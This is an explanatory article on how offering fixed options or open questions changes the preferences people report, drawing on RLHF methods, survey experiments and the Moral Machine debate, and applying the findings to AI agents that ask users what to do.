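# Fixed options or free answers: how the form of a question shapes what people tell an AI they want

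## The ways an AI system can ask a person what they want

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them. Economists, psychologists and pollsters have done this for decades. Developers of AI systems now need it too, because they train models using people's judgments of the outputs and build agents that stop mid-task to ask what to do next. One form of question offers an option set, a list of answers from which the person picks. Another is the open-ended question, which the person answers in their own words. People do not always report the same preference in both forms, so the choice of form can affect what an AI system does.

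An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as moving files, sending email or buying things, and its principal is the person it acts for. Suppose a principal tells her agent to "tidy the project folder". The agent finds forty old contracts there, some signed and some only drafts, and its instructions don't cover them, so it has to ask. If she went through the files herself, she would keep the signed contracts where they are until an audit in the spring and throw the drafts away. The agent could ask her in at least five ways.

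| Form | What the principal sees |
|---|---|
| Approve or deny | "Delete the 40 old contracts?" with the buttons Approve and Deny |
| Pairwise comparison | "Which is better: deleting the old contracts, or moving them to an archive?" |
| Three options | "What should happen to the old contracts?" with Delete, Archive and Leave |
| Three options plus "other" | The same list, with a fourth line where she can type |
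| Open-ended question | "What should happen to the old contracts?" with an empty box |

Suppose an agent asks a user for permission to delete some contracts, and she presses Deny. The agent now knows that she would rather keep the contracts than delete them, and very little else. She may object only to losing the signed ones, or to losing any of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all human feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. On their account, a person who switches a robot off has chosen "stop here" over "carry on", and the robot can infer that she preferred stopping. A denial works in the same way. An approval shows only that she likes deletion at least as well as no deletion, not that she would have proposed it.

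The pairwise comparison misses something different. If she picks the archive, the agent learns that she prefers archiving to deleting, but not whether she wants the contracts to leave the folder at all, since both actions remove them. Jeon and colleagues give an example in which a person compares two routes for a robot, one across a rug and one around it. Among simple scoring rules that add up weighted features of a route, her choice of the route around the rug eliminates the half that reward walking on it. But because both routes end at the goal, the robot doesn't learn how much she cares about it getting there.

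With three options, a click on Leave gives the agent two comparisons, because the person chose Leave over both Delete and Archive. This list is a forced choice, which means it accepts only the listed answers and has no opt-out option ("none", "equal", "don't know" or "other"). Our principal, who wants the two kinds of contract treated differently, would probably click Leave as the safest of the three. Someone who wanted every file left alone would click it too, and the agent cannot tell the two people apart. Adding an "other" line makes the same click slightly better evidence of what the person wants, because they could have written something else, though how much better depends on how much trouble they find typing.

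In the empty box she might write that the signed files stay until the audit is over and the drafts can go. That gives the agent a distinction, a reason and a time limit that none of the lists contained. The agent still has to work out which files count as drafts and whether "go" means the recycle bin or permanent deletion. Because she did not mention an archive, it also cannot tell whether she rejected the idea or never thought of it. Jeon and colleagues would describe her sentence as a choice from everything she could have said. They add that reasoning from a set nobody can observe is risky, because the system may guess the set wrong.

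### Where each form appears

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people preferred, mainly uses pairwise comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from which modern RLHF descends, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, so the choice was not strictly forced. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left the incomparable pairs out of the data. Contractors took three to five seconds per query on average, and whole experiments needed between thirty minutes and five hours of human time, which partly explains the method's appeal.

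With language models, people began ranking longer lists. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives thirty-six pairs. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used to compare responses for early versions of its model Claude. The scale had no midpoint, so people couldn't report a tie, and the developers kept only which response had won for training. The public comparison site Arena does let people report a tie. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes the pairwise format as a convention rather than a requirement.

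One reason not to simply ask people to write down what they want is that judging is easier than composing. Lambert gives this as a core reason why preference data work, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but could not demonstrate it. Another reason is that developers may not be able to use written answers. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call for feedback that people find natural to give, that is informative about their values, and that developers can use to align a system. They thought comments in an open text box might well be natural and informative, but that the methods of the time could not make use of them. This is largely no longer a problem for an agent in the middle of a task, since a language model can read the principal's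 sentence and act on it. It is still a problem in training, where Lambert reports that developers make little use of written critiques.

Forced choices are also common in surveys of moral views. The best known is the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave forced choices to AI models. They described pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and told each model to reply with only "A" or "B". They presented every pair in both orders and pooled the answers, because the order can affect the reply.

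Agents that ask clarifying questions also mostly offer lists. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how such questions affect people's dealings with language models, uses eighteen researcher-written questions with two options each, and every option states a benefit and a downside. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) compares two conditions that closely match forms in the table. In one, a simulated user must take the closest of three generated options even when none fits; in the other, the user gets the same three options plus a fourth that accepts free text. Commercial practice is similar. Anthropic explains in its developer documentation for agents built on Claude that the model writes two to four options for each question, and concedes that these "won't always cover what users want". An "Other" field lets people answer in their own words, but the developer of each application has to add it.

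Permission prompts, in which an agent asks to take an action, add further options to the approve-or-deny form. A typical prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers "Yes", "No", a "Yes" that also covers the same command in future, and a "Yes" that lets an automatic classifier handle later approvals.

### From a choice to a value

To learn anything from a click, a system needs an assumption about how wants produce clicks. The usual one is the softmax choice rule, under which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value to her:

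$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here $C$ is the option set, $r(c)$ is the value of option $c$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the principal picks what she values most. Suppose Leave is worth 2 to her, Archive 1 and Delete 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so she picks Leave about 67% of the time, Archive 24% and Delete 9%. She would pick Leave 95% of the time if $\beta$ were 3, and would pick at random if it were 0.

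The sum in the formula's denominator includes only the options on the list. The answer she really wanted, keeping the signed contracts and deleting the drafts, might be worth 5 to her, but it doesn't affect the percentages because it isn't listed. The percentages would also be the same if the three options were worth −8, −9 and −10, because the common factor cancels. Choices from a list can therefore show which option she likes better, and repeated choices can show roughly by how much, but they can't show whether she likes any of them. Lambert makes a similar point about training: the "chosen" response in a training pair is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Adding "none of these" to the list recovers some of this information, since a person who passes it over gives at least some sign that the option she chose was acceptable.

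A reward model applies the rule to pairs. It is a model that learns from people's choices to predict how good they would judge an output, and it gives each output a single number. With two options and $\beta$ at 1, the formula depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

For each recorded comparison, training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the model scores two outputs at 1 and 0, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses that output and 1.31 if they choose the other. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. A tie counts as half a vote for each output and pulls their scores together. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that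 people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters still make some mistakes when the right answer is obvious. This kept the predictions from going above 95%, however far apart the scores were. Once the reward model fits the data, developers train the AI model to produce outputs that score highly.

Each comparison takes little effort, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) notes that it carries so little information that a reward model can easily credit the wrong feature of an output. Comparisons also don't record how strongly a person prefers one option. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which evaluators always see action A as worth 1. They see action B as worth 10 on 40% of examples and, because they overlook its merits, as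 worth 0 on the rest. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B's average perceived value is 4.

### Constraining, distorting and constructing

The principal's click on one of her three options can mislead the agent in several ways, each of which requires different evidence.

A list can constrain a person when the answer she wants to give is not on it and she has no way to add it. A system learning from her choice then wrongly assumes she was considering only the listed options, an error Casper and colleagues call choice set misspecification. Constraint is comparatively easy to detect, because researchers can add a blank line to the list and see whether people write on it, without having to know what they "really" want.

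A list of options can also change a person's answer, even when it includes the one they would have given unprompted. For example, someone who would have typed "leave them all" into an empty box might click Archive when shown Delete, Archive and Leave, because archiving looks like a reasonable compromise.

The person may also have had no answer before the agent asked. Someone who has not thought about the contracts in years may decide while reading the options, and might have decided differently if the agent had offered others. In that case the list helped form her preference, and it is hard to say what it could have distorted.

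*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used to distinguish three views of people's preferences. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, people have values and report them as best they can, perhaps with bias, so the form of a question can distort their answers. Another calls pitches as they are. If people know their wants that directly, the main harm a fixed set of options can do is leave something out. The third says pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", which represents the view that people construct their preferences when asked. Slovic mostly agrees with the third umpire, but claims only that preferences are often constructed, not that they always are.

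Much of the evidence is that people give different answers to equivalent questions. This violates what Slovic calls procedure invariance, the principle that a preference should not depend on the method of asking. The result alone does not show whether a question distorted an existing preference or people constructed one while answering, or, if there was distortion, which answer was distorted. Slovic discusses people who choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Researchers speak of "overpricing", but he points out that using this term does not establish that the price, rather than the choice, is the wrong measure of what people prefer.

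Showing that a list distorts people's answers requires a benchmark, some other measure of what they wanted. *Ask Before You Optimize* gave its simulated user a private fact and could check whether any listed option matched it. No such record exists for real users. Economists face the same difficulty. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) separates revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Its suggested evidence for normative preferences includes what people report, what they choose once they have experience, and what they would choose if well informed. When an AI system asks the questions, there are four main candidates for the benchmark.

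People forget things when they face an empty box, so a free answer is an imperfect standard for what they want, though studies that compare a list with an open box often use it as one. If a person types "delete them" about her files but prefers "Archive" when she sees it in a list, seeing the list has probably helped her give a more accurate answer. Her later behaviour is harder to dismiss as evidence of what she wants. If she spends an afternoon hunting for a signed contract, archiving it was a mistake. But this evidence comes late, and the agent's own action affects it, because she cannot reopen a file the agent has deleted.

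A less demanding test is to compare a person's answers across formats. If she gives the same answer when choosing from a list, choosing between two options and answering freely, the form of the question probably did not produce it, although all three formats could share a bias. If her answers differ, there is a problem, but the test does not show where. The remaining test is to ask what she wants after she has seen the alternatives and what they would lead to, and has had time to reflect. Her answer then is probably closest to what most people mean by what she "really" wants. However, it takes the most effort to collect, and reflection may create the preference it is supposed to check.

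Conitzer and colleagues doubt that the "true" values behind such corrections always correspond to anything real. They also warn that a developer who may discard answers as distorted could also discard feedback that is merely inconvenient.

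## Answers that are missing from the list, and answers the list suggests

A list can constrain people by leaving out the answer they have. It can also change their answer by suggesting one they would not have thought of on their own.

Omission and suggestion need different fixes. A developer can reduce omission by adding the missing answer, or a line where people can type it. Neither step reduces suggestion, and a longer list can suggest more. Omission always loses information, but suggestion may help if it reminds a person of something that suits her better. Both can happen in one click, when a person whose own answer is missing has to choose something else and picks an option she had never considered.

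Nearly all the evidence on how often this happens comes from opinion surveys. Survey researchers have argued since the 1940s about open questions and "closed" ones, which come with a list of answers. They usually compare the two with split-ballot experiments, in which they put different versions of a question to comparable samples of people and see whether the answers differ.

### What people want in a job

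Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published the best-known of these experiments in 1979, and *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) gives the details. Both versions of the question asked people what they would most prefer in a job. In the open version people answered however they liked, and in the closed version they chose from five things on a card the interviewer handed them. The researchers then coded the open answers by sorting them into categories, which they matched to the card where they could.

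| What people most prefer in a job | Closed version | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | almost identical |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost identical |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Something not on the card | about 1% | nearly 60% |

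Nearly 60% of the open answers fit none of the five options on the card. The most common of these were satisfaction or liking the job (17.0%), pleasant or enjoyable work (15.4%) and working conditions (14.9%). Almost no one who had the card gave such answers.

Accomplishment, which gained 38 points, and advancement, which gained 15, took up almost all of the share left by the missing answers. The shares for pay and job security hardly differed between the versions. The two gains probably have different causes. Someone who would have said that she wants to like her work loses fairly little by choosing the option about important work and accomplishment, because it is the closest one on the list. Much of the 38 points could come from people choosing the nearest match in this way. The omission of their own answers would then matter little to them, but a reader of the closed results would badly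 overestimate how many people put accomplishment first. The gain for advancement looks more like suggestion, since fewer than 2% of people mentioned promotion unprompted and it is an odd substitute for "pleasant work" or "good conditions".

The experiment can't settle the matter, because nobody answered both versions of the question. The size of the gap also depends on the coding. The researchers matched "accomplishment" on the card to a category of open answers they called "stimulating work". Another coder might have put some of the answers about enjoyable work there too, which would have shrunk the gap.

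In the job experiment, the card changed the differences between groups as well as the totals. With the card, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement, but the open answers showed no such difference. In two follow-up experiments, people with more education picked job security from the list less often, but the open answers again showed no clear trend. Kalton and Schuman explain that experienced analysts tend to distrust raw percentages because the question affects them, and look at differences between groups instead, on the assumption that the effect cancels out. A developer who compares groups of users by what they click makes the same assumption.

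Schuman and Presser found an even wider gap when they asked what was most important for preparing children for life. When the list included "to think for themselves", 61.5% of people chose it, but only 4.6% gave that answer when there was no list.

### Newer polls

Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design* describes a poll taken just after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters, "What one issue mattered most to you in deciding how you voted for president?" Some voters heard five options and others heard none. Of those who heard the options, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who named an issue themselves. Answers outside the five made up 43% of the open responses and 8% of the closed ones.

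Offering the list moved about 35 percentage points of answers onto its five options, 23 of them onto the economy. Both figures for the economy may be accurate measures of different things. The 35% are voters for whom the economy came to mind first, while the 58% are voters who gave it the most weight among five issues that somebody else had picked. This was the autumn of the financial crisis, so many people who named another issue unprompted presumably cared about the economy too.

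A web experiment from 2001 had milder results. Reja and colleagues (2003) asked people to name the most critical problem facing the internet, using one open version of the question and two closed ones. Answers that appeared in both kinds of question got higher percentages from the lists, as in the other experiments, and people who had no list gave a much more varied set of answers. But the ranking of the problems did not differ significantly. In the job experiment the ranking did change, since advancement came second among the five answers on the card but fell below both pay and security in the open answers. A system that only needs to know the most popular answer therefore can't assume that a list is safe to use.

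Another Pew experiment, from January 2002, comes close to isolating the effect of suggestion. Pew asked half of the sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, "the war on terrorism" replaced "foreign policy", and 33% chose domestic policy while 52% chose the war on terrorism. Most people would count the war on terrorism as largely part of foreign policy, so someone who thought it the most important matter had a suitable answer in both versions, yet the narrower label drew many more people. Some respondents may have thought of terrorism as a domestic matter, though, which would weaken this interpretation.

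If an agent labels an option "Archive", it may get a different number of clicks than if the agent labels it "Move to the 2019 archive, where you can still search them", even if both labels describe the same action.

### Whether an "other" line is enough

People often choose a listed answer even when they can add their own. In the job experiment, people chose from the card as the interviewer had told them to, but Pew's voters could volunteer an issue that was not among the five listed. Judging by the open version of the question, about 43% of them had such an issue, but at most 8% gave it. So at least four in five of the voters whose answer was missing gave a listed one instead.

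Those voters may not have realised they could go outside the list, since a survey can accept unlisted answers without inviting them. But an explicit invitation doesn't seem to help much. Schwarz and Hippler conclude in *Response alternatives* (1990), a review of the psychology behind these effects, that people are unlikely to report an opinion that is missing from the list even when it includes an "other" category, which they rarely use. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tried a deliberately bad list in 1987. They asked Americans for the most important problem facing the country, listed four problems that people seldom name unprompted, and told respondents they could name a different one. Most chose one of the four anyway.

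That experiment helps tell the two effects apart because everyone was allowed to give an answer that wasn't on the list. Either the four problems seemed more important once people had read them, or people took the list to show what the researchers wanted to hear about. Schuman calls the second explanation "question constraint". Schwarz and Hippler explain that respondents assume they have to keep to the answers they are given.

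It is uncertain how far this carries over to an AI agent. A user who sees three buttons and an "Other" field is in much the same position as a survey respondent, and typing takes more effort than speaking to an interviewer. But the user, unlike someone answering a poll, has a stake in the result. The owner of forty contracts may well type an answer if all three buttons would do something she dislikes. She is less likely to bother if one of them is only slightly worse than what she had in mind, and in that case an unused "Other" field is weak evidence that the list was complete.

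### Why people take up what a list suggests

Memory is part of the explanation. Schwarz and Hippler treat an open question as a free-recall task, in which people must produce an answer, and a closed question as a recognition task, in which they only judge the answers listed. Recognition is easier, so people give any particular opinion less often in response to an open question than when they choose from a list that includes it.

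People also treat a questionnaire as a conversation. In ordinary talk, listeners assume that what a speaker brings up is relevant, and Schwarz and Hippler argue that respondents assume the same about the options. Respondents therefore infer from the list what the researcher considers a sensible answer, and sometimes what the researcher believes to be normal.

The options in a list can influence people's answers even when no answer is missing. In a study of how much television people watch, one group chose from a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" a day to "more than two and a half hours". Another group's scale ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". Both scales covered every possible amount, but 16.2% of people given the low scale reported watching for more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% of those given the high scale. People don't remember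 each evening's viewing separately, so they estimate, and they seem to have taken the middle of the scale as what a typical person watches. The sample was small, 132 people, but the difference is large, and it concerns a fact about people's own lives rather than an opinion on a remote subject.

Even the numbers next to the options can change what the options mean to people. In a representative sample of German adults, people rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points were numbered 0 to 10, 34% chose a point from 0 to 5. When they were numbered −5 to +5, only 13% chose one of the same six points, now numbered −5 to 0. Schwarz and Hippler report that people took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it was numbered 0, and outright failure when it was numbered −5.

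The order of the options seems to matter less than which options are listed. Kalton and Schuman report a slight advantage for the first option on written lists. In experiments with four simple questions that interviewers read aloud, an option gained about two percentage points when it came first, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

A list can also influence answers to later questions. According to Pew, people who have answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to mention the ideas in those questions when a related open question follows, which is why its surveys generally put open questions about national problems near the beginning. By the same logic, people who type in an "Other" field below three options don't give the answer they would have given in an empty box, because they have already read the options. An agent that needs both free and fixed-choice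 answers should ask the open question before it shows any list.

### What open answers leave out

Kalton and Schuman point out that split-ballot experiments seldom show which question is better. Open answers are also biased, towards whatever comes to mind first. In one of Schuman and Presser's comparisons, which Schwarz and Hippler cite, people mentioned security as an important feature of a job 13% less often when the question was open. The difference probably comes from people who cared about security but were thinking of something else. Schwarz and Hippler recommend open questions for finding out what is on people's minds, and lists for getting them to weigh a large set of issues against each other, which an agent often needs them to do.

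People also leave out what they take for granted. Schwarz and Hippler argue that respondents seldom volunteer an answer that seems self-evident, because a helpful speaker doesn't tell others what they already know, and that listing the answer as an option signals that the researcher wants to hear it anyway. Instructions to an agent have many such gaps. Someone who writes "get rid of the old drafts" will not add that the agent should keep the only copy of a draft still under negotiation, because that seems obvious to her. Seeing the option "Delete all drafts, including the two edited this week" would remind her of it.

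Some people don't answer open questions. Pew Research Center notes that closed questions have lower non-response, both online and by phone, and Schwarz and Hippler add that non-response to open questions is higher among less educated people, who may be unsure what sort of answer the researcher wants. Geer (1988), however, in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, examined the suspicion that open questions measure how articulate people are rather than what they think. In American political surveys, he found that almost everybody answered, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open questions in general. In surveys around the 2013 German election, non-response was below 8% on open questions asking non-voters for their reasons and below 2% on the closed questions. Those interviews were face to face, though, and it is easier to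 ignore an empty text box on a phone than an interviewer.

*Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reviews what economists have learned about open questions. It cites Reja and colleagues, who found that open questions produce more missing answers and more inadequate ones, and other research in which older, retired and unemployed people were more likely to respond. People on mobile devices tend to write shorter and less thoughtful answers. A larger text box helps somewhat, as does telling people that the question is important and that they should take their time.

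Even a willing respondent may write something of little use. In a survey that Haaland and colleagues describe in their review, people predicted the effects of economic shocks and then explained their reasoning. One person might write only that they used their knowledge of economics, while another might set out the whole chain of causes. Haaland and colleagues see the choice of format as a trade-off between bias and variance, because the options on a list may push everyone's answers in the same direction, while free answers are less biased but noisier.

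With a thousand respondents, the noise in open answers largely averages out but the bias from fixed options doesn't, so a pollster has reason to prefer open questions. An agent asks one person once, so nothing averages out, and a vague answer from her may be worse than a slightly biased choice from a list. But unlike a questionnaire, the agent can ask her what she meant. Haaland and colleagues see the same promise in AI-led interviews, because they allow follow-up questions.

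The largest practical objection to open questions has been coding. Designing the categories and sorting answers into them is slow, and both steps involve subjective judgements. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, argues that closed questions came to dominate surveys because coding is expensive, not because open questions had proved to be poor measures. In an experiment, he found that open answers do, on balance, reflect the concerns that are important to people. Language models have since made the sorting much cheaper. Haaland and colleagues still advise checking a model's coding against human coders', particularly where the answers call for fine judgements.

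### When recognising an answer proves little

People can pick out an answer they never knew if the rest of the list makes it stand out. This weakens the argument from memory, that lists help people report what they already think. The effect is easiest to see in questions about facts, where there is a right answer to check.

In March 2017, researchers asked a national sample of American adults questions about politics, such as who the chief justice of the Supreme Court was. They randomly varied whether people saw a list of answers, whether it had three options or five, and whether the wrong options were plausible. For the chief justice, the plausible wrong options included William Rehnquist, who had held the post before John Roberts, and Clarence Thomas, who sat on the court with him. The implausible ones were people who had never been prominent in public life. Every list also had a "don't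 know" option. Compared with the open question, a list of five plausible options raised the share of correct answers by 6 percentage points, while a list of three with implausible wrong options raised it by 35.

So the difference between one list and another was much larger than the difference between a hard list and no list. If the lists had only reminded people of the right answer, it is hard to see why obscure wrong answers would have helped so much. Much of the 35 points must come from people ruling out names they had never heard of, or guessing with better odds.

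Preferences have no answer key, so nobody can run quite the same test on them. But the result is a reason to be cautious about claiming that lists in themselves reveal what people really want. A principal who picks "Archive" when the other options are "Delete permanently" and "Email to all staff" has told the agent almost nothing about whether they want archiving.

Schuman and Presser reached a mixed view. Kalton and Schuman report that Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that the closed answers were sometimes more valid when an open question and a properly constructed closed one disagreed. In a passage from their book that Rosenfeld Media quotes, Schuman and Presser say their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions", but add that dropping open questions altogether would be a serious mistake. The finding about closed answers covers only properly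 constructed questions, and a researcher can hardly construct one without first finding out what people say when they have no list.

### Building the list from people's own answers

The standard advice is therefore to begin with an open question and turn the answers into a list. Pew describes researchers who ask open questions in a pilot study, then offer the most common answers as options in the main survey. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, suggest putting the open question to a random sample of the same population in an earlier survey, because a handful of interviews may miss the less common views. In their example, a researcher writing options for a questionnaire about abortion first needs to know how broadly people define abortion, and whether some of them include contraception.

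They also revive the random probe, which Schuman proposed in 1966. After a closed question, the interviewer asks a random subset of respondents to explain their answer in their own words. This costs little and can expose a bad list while the survey is still running. An agent's developer could similarly ask one user in fifty, after they click an option, whether it was what they had wanted.

Schuman and Presser tested the pilot method on their own job question. They wrote a new list using categories from the open answers and ran the comparison twice more. The new list covered 58% of the open answers, up from a little over 40%, but the two versions still produced different shares for the five categories they had in common. This result is disappointing for the method, but it was not a pure test, because the researchers also wanted the list to serve the original question's theoretical purpose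 and so did not simply take the five most frequent answers. Based on the first experiment's figures, those five would have covered roughly 80%. Anyone who writes a list for a particular purpose, such as testing a theory or matching the actions a piece of software can perform, will probably lose some coverage in the same way.

A list can also grow while people answer it. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik describes a project that he and Karen Levy ran with the New York City Mayor's Office, which wanted ideas for a greener city. The office supplied the first 25 ideas. Visitors to the site saw two ideas at a time and chose the better one or said that they couldn't decide. They could also add an idea of their own at any point, and others could judge it once the office had approved it. In about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and contributed 464 ideas. Eight of the ten highest-scoring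 ideas came from participants.

The participants' ideas were not necessarily better on average than the office's. They outnumbered the original 25 by more than eighteen to one, and even if the office had approved only half of them, chance would have given them about nine of the top ten places. Still, a survey limited to the 25 ideas, which the office had drawn from its earlier outreach to residents, would have missed eight of the ten that people liked best. The project also suggests that people will add to a list when adding is a prominent part of the task, though participants who seek out a website about city planning are probably keener than most.

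Drawing the options from answers that people gave spontaneously in a pilot does not stop the list from suggesting answers. Respondents still see what other people said, and the most popular answers may be the most tempting to adopt. Uncommon answers will also be left out however good the pilot was, because Pew recommends four or perhaps five options in most cases, since people have trouble keeping more in mind. Omitting a view held by 1% of people is a small error for a pollster measuring public opinion, but an agent whose principal is in that 1% needs the answer that was left out.

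Piloting also only works for questions that many people will face. A developer can collect free answers to "How should I handle duplicate files?" from thousands of users and write a decent list of options from them, but can't do the same for a question about forty particular contracts in one person's folder, some of which she needs until an audit in the spring.

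## Being made to choose with no way to decline or call it equal

Even when developers can't pilot a question, they can add a way to opt out, such as "none" or "treat them equally", to almost any list of answers. A dispute over the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, shows how much this can change people's responses.

### Forty million choices between two groups

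*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the website saw a car that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. They clicked on the outcome they preferred and had no button for calling the two equal.

The accidents varied in nine ways. Six concerned the victims: humans or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, and high or low in social status. The other three were whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the car would spare its passengers or people on the road, and whether it had to swerve. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could use conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature contributes to people's choices when several change at once.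 They expressed each result as a difference between two probabilities. For example, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues proposed these three as possible building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics that policymakers should consider. They found weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. They recognized that the preference for the young conflicted with Germany's 2017 ethical rules for automated driving, which prohibit distinctions based on personal features. They wrote that governments need not follow public opinion but should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices children. They also warned that their participants were self-selected,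 so the data could not settle what societies want.

The 49-point figure is an average that very different populations could have produced. Everybody might spare the young about three times out of four. Or 49% of people might always spare the young, while the other 51% decide on grounds other than age and so spare young and old equally often. In the second case, a narrow majority wants age not to count, but the survey result would still look like a strong preference for the young.

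### Adding "treat equally"

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine took unequal treatment for granted and asked people only whom to favor. They dropped the accident scenes and asked eight questions about policy, one for each feature except species. One question was whether self-driving cars should kill children and save elderly people, or the reverse. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned 1,129 people to versions with two answers and 1,223 to versions with a third, which for this question was to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". The samples were designed to resemble the populations of the United States and Britain.

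The group offered two answers closely reproduced the Moral Machine's results. For example, 87.7% chose to save women rather than men. In the group offered three answers, 97.9% wanted cars to treat men and women equally, and 77.3% wanted the same for young and old. "Treat equally" was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

Bigman and Gray wondered whether people liked the third answer only because it didn't mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel, they reworded that answer to say that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

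A third study asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car took account only of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other also considered age, gender and status. Most people, 89.9%, chose the first car. But this was itself a forced choice, and it bundled the personal features together, so someone who wanted cars to protect children but ignore wealth had no option that matched their view.

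Bigman and Gray also imagined a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, but that would not mean people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race.

### The reply, and half a million sliders

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published a reply alongside the criticism. They accepted that their visitors had no way to state a preference for equality, but argued that the two projects' methods were too different for a direct comparison. The Moral Machine measured how people weigh priorities against each other, whereas Bigman and Gray asked about each priority alone. Visitors who thought age irrelevant could also have ignored it and decided by something else. According to the reply, if millions had done so, age would have come last among the nine features.

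That would be true if nearly all visitors had ignored age, but if half had, the result for age could still have looked strong, as in the example above. The difference in method also can't explain what Bigman and Gray found within their own experiment, because the group given two answers to choose from used the new method and still got the old results. Still, asking about one feature at a time may have made equality more attractive, because nobody had to give anything up for it.

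The objection about wording is harder to dismiss. The word "kill" appeared in the first two answers but not in the third, "treat equally". Awad and colleagues pointed out that one could describe the same policy as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When the second study mentioned killing in the third answer too, that answer's share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It fell from 77.3% to 61.1% for age, but by only about five points for gender. The second study also used a different panel, so the wording may not account for the whole drop. Still, the drop is too large for 77% to be a precise measure of support for ignoring age.

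The reply also included new data from a page with nine sliders, one for each feature, which Moral Machine visitors could open after 13 decisions. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a visitor who wanted equal treatment could put it in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the middle for gender, fitness, social status, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course, but not for species, number of lives, age or lawfulness.

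The sliders avoided loaded wording, but the website set each one's starting position from a rough estimate of the visitor's earlier choices, so people who had kept sparing children found the age slider already set towards the baby. Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sliders that people had moved and found a similar pattern. This check helps, but a person can move a slider and still be influenced by where it started, and someone who has just made 13 forced choices may want to appear consistent with them.

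Social status was the only feature on which the sliders clearly contradicted the earlier choices. People had tended to spare high-status characters when forced to choose, but they asked for equality when the sliders let them. Awad and colleagues thought these people would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their choices, which is very close to Bigman and Gray's argument. By the end of the exchange, both teams had data showing that equality was the most common answer for gender, fitness and status, and that the number of lives mattered. They still disagreed most clearly about age.

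### What a car should do with "equally"

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people want impartiality, which they define, following the philosopher Bernard Gert, as certain considerations having no influence on the decision. Impartiality excludes some reasons for acting but doesn't determine which action to take, so a car that is certain to hit somebody can't follow the instruction "treat them equally" without a further rule.

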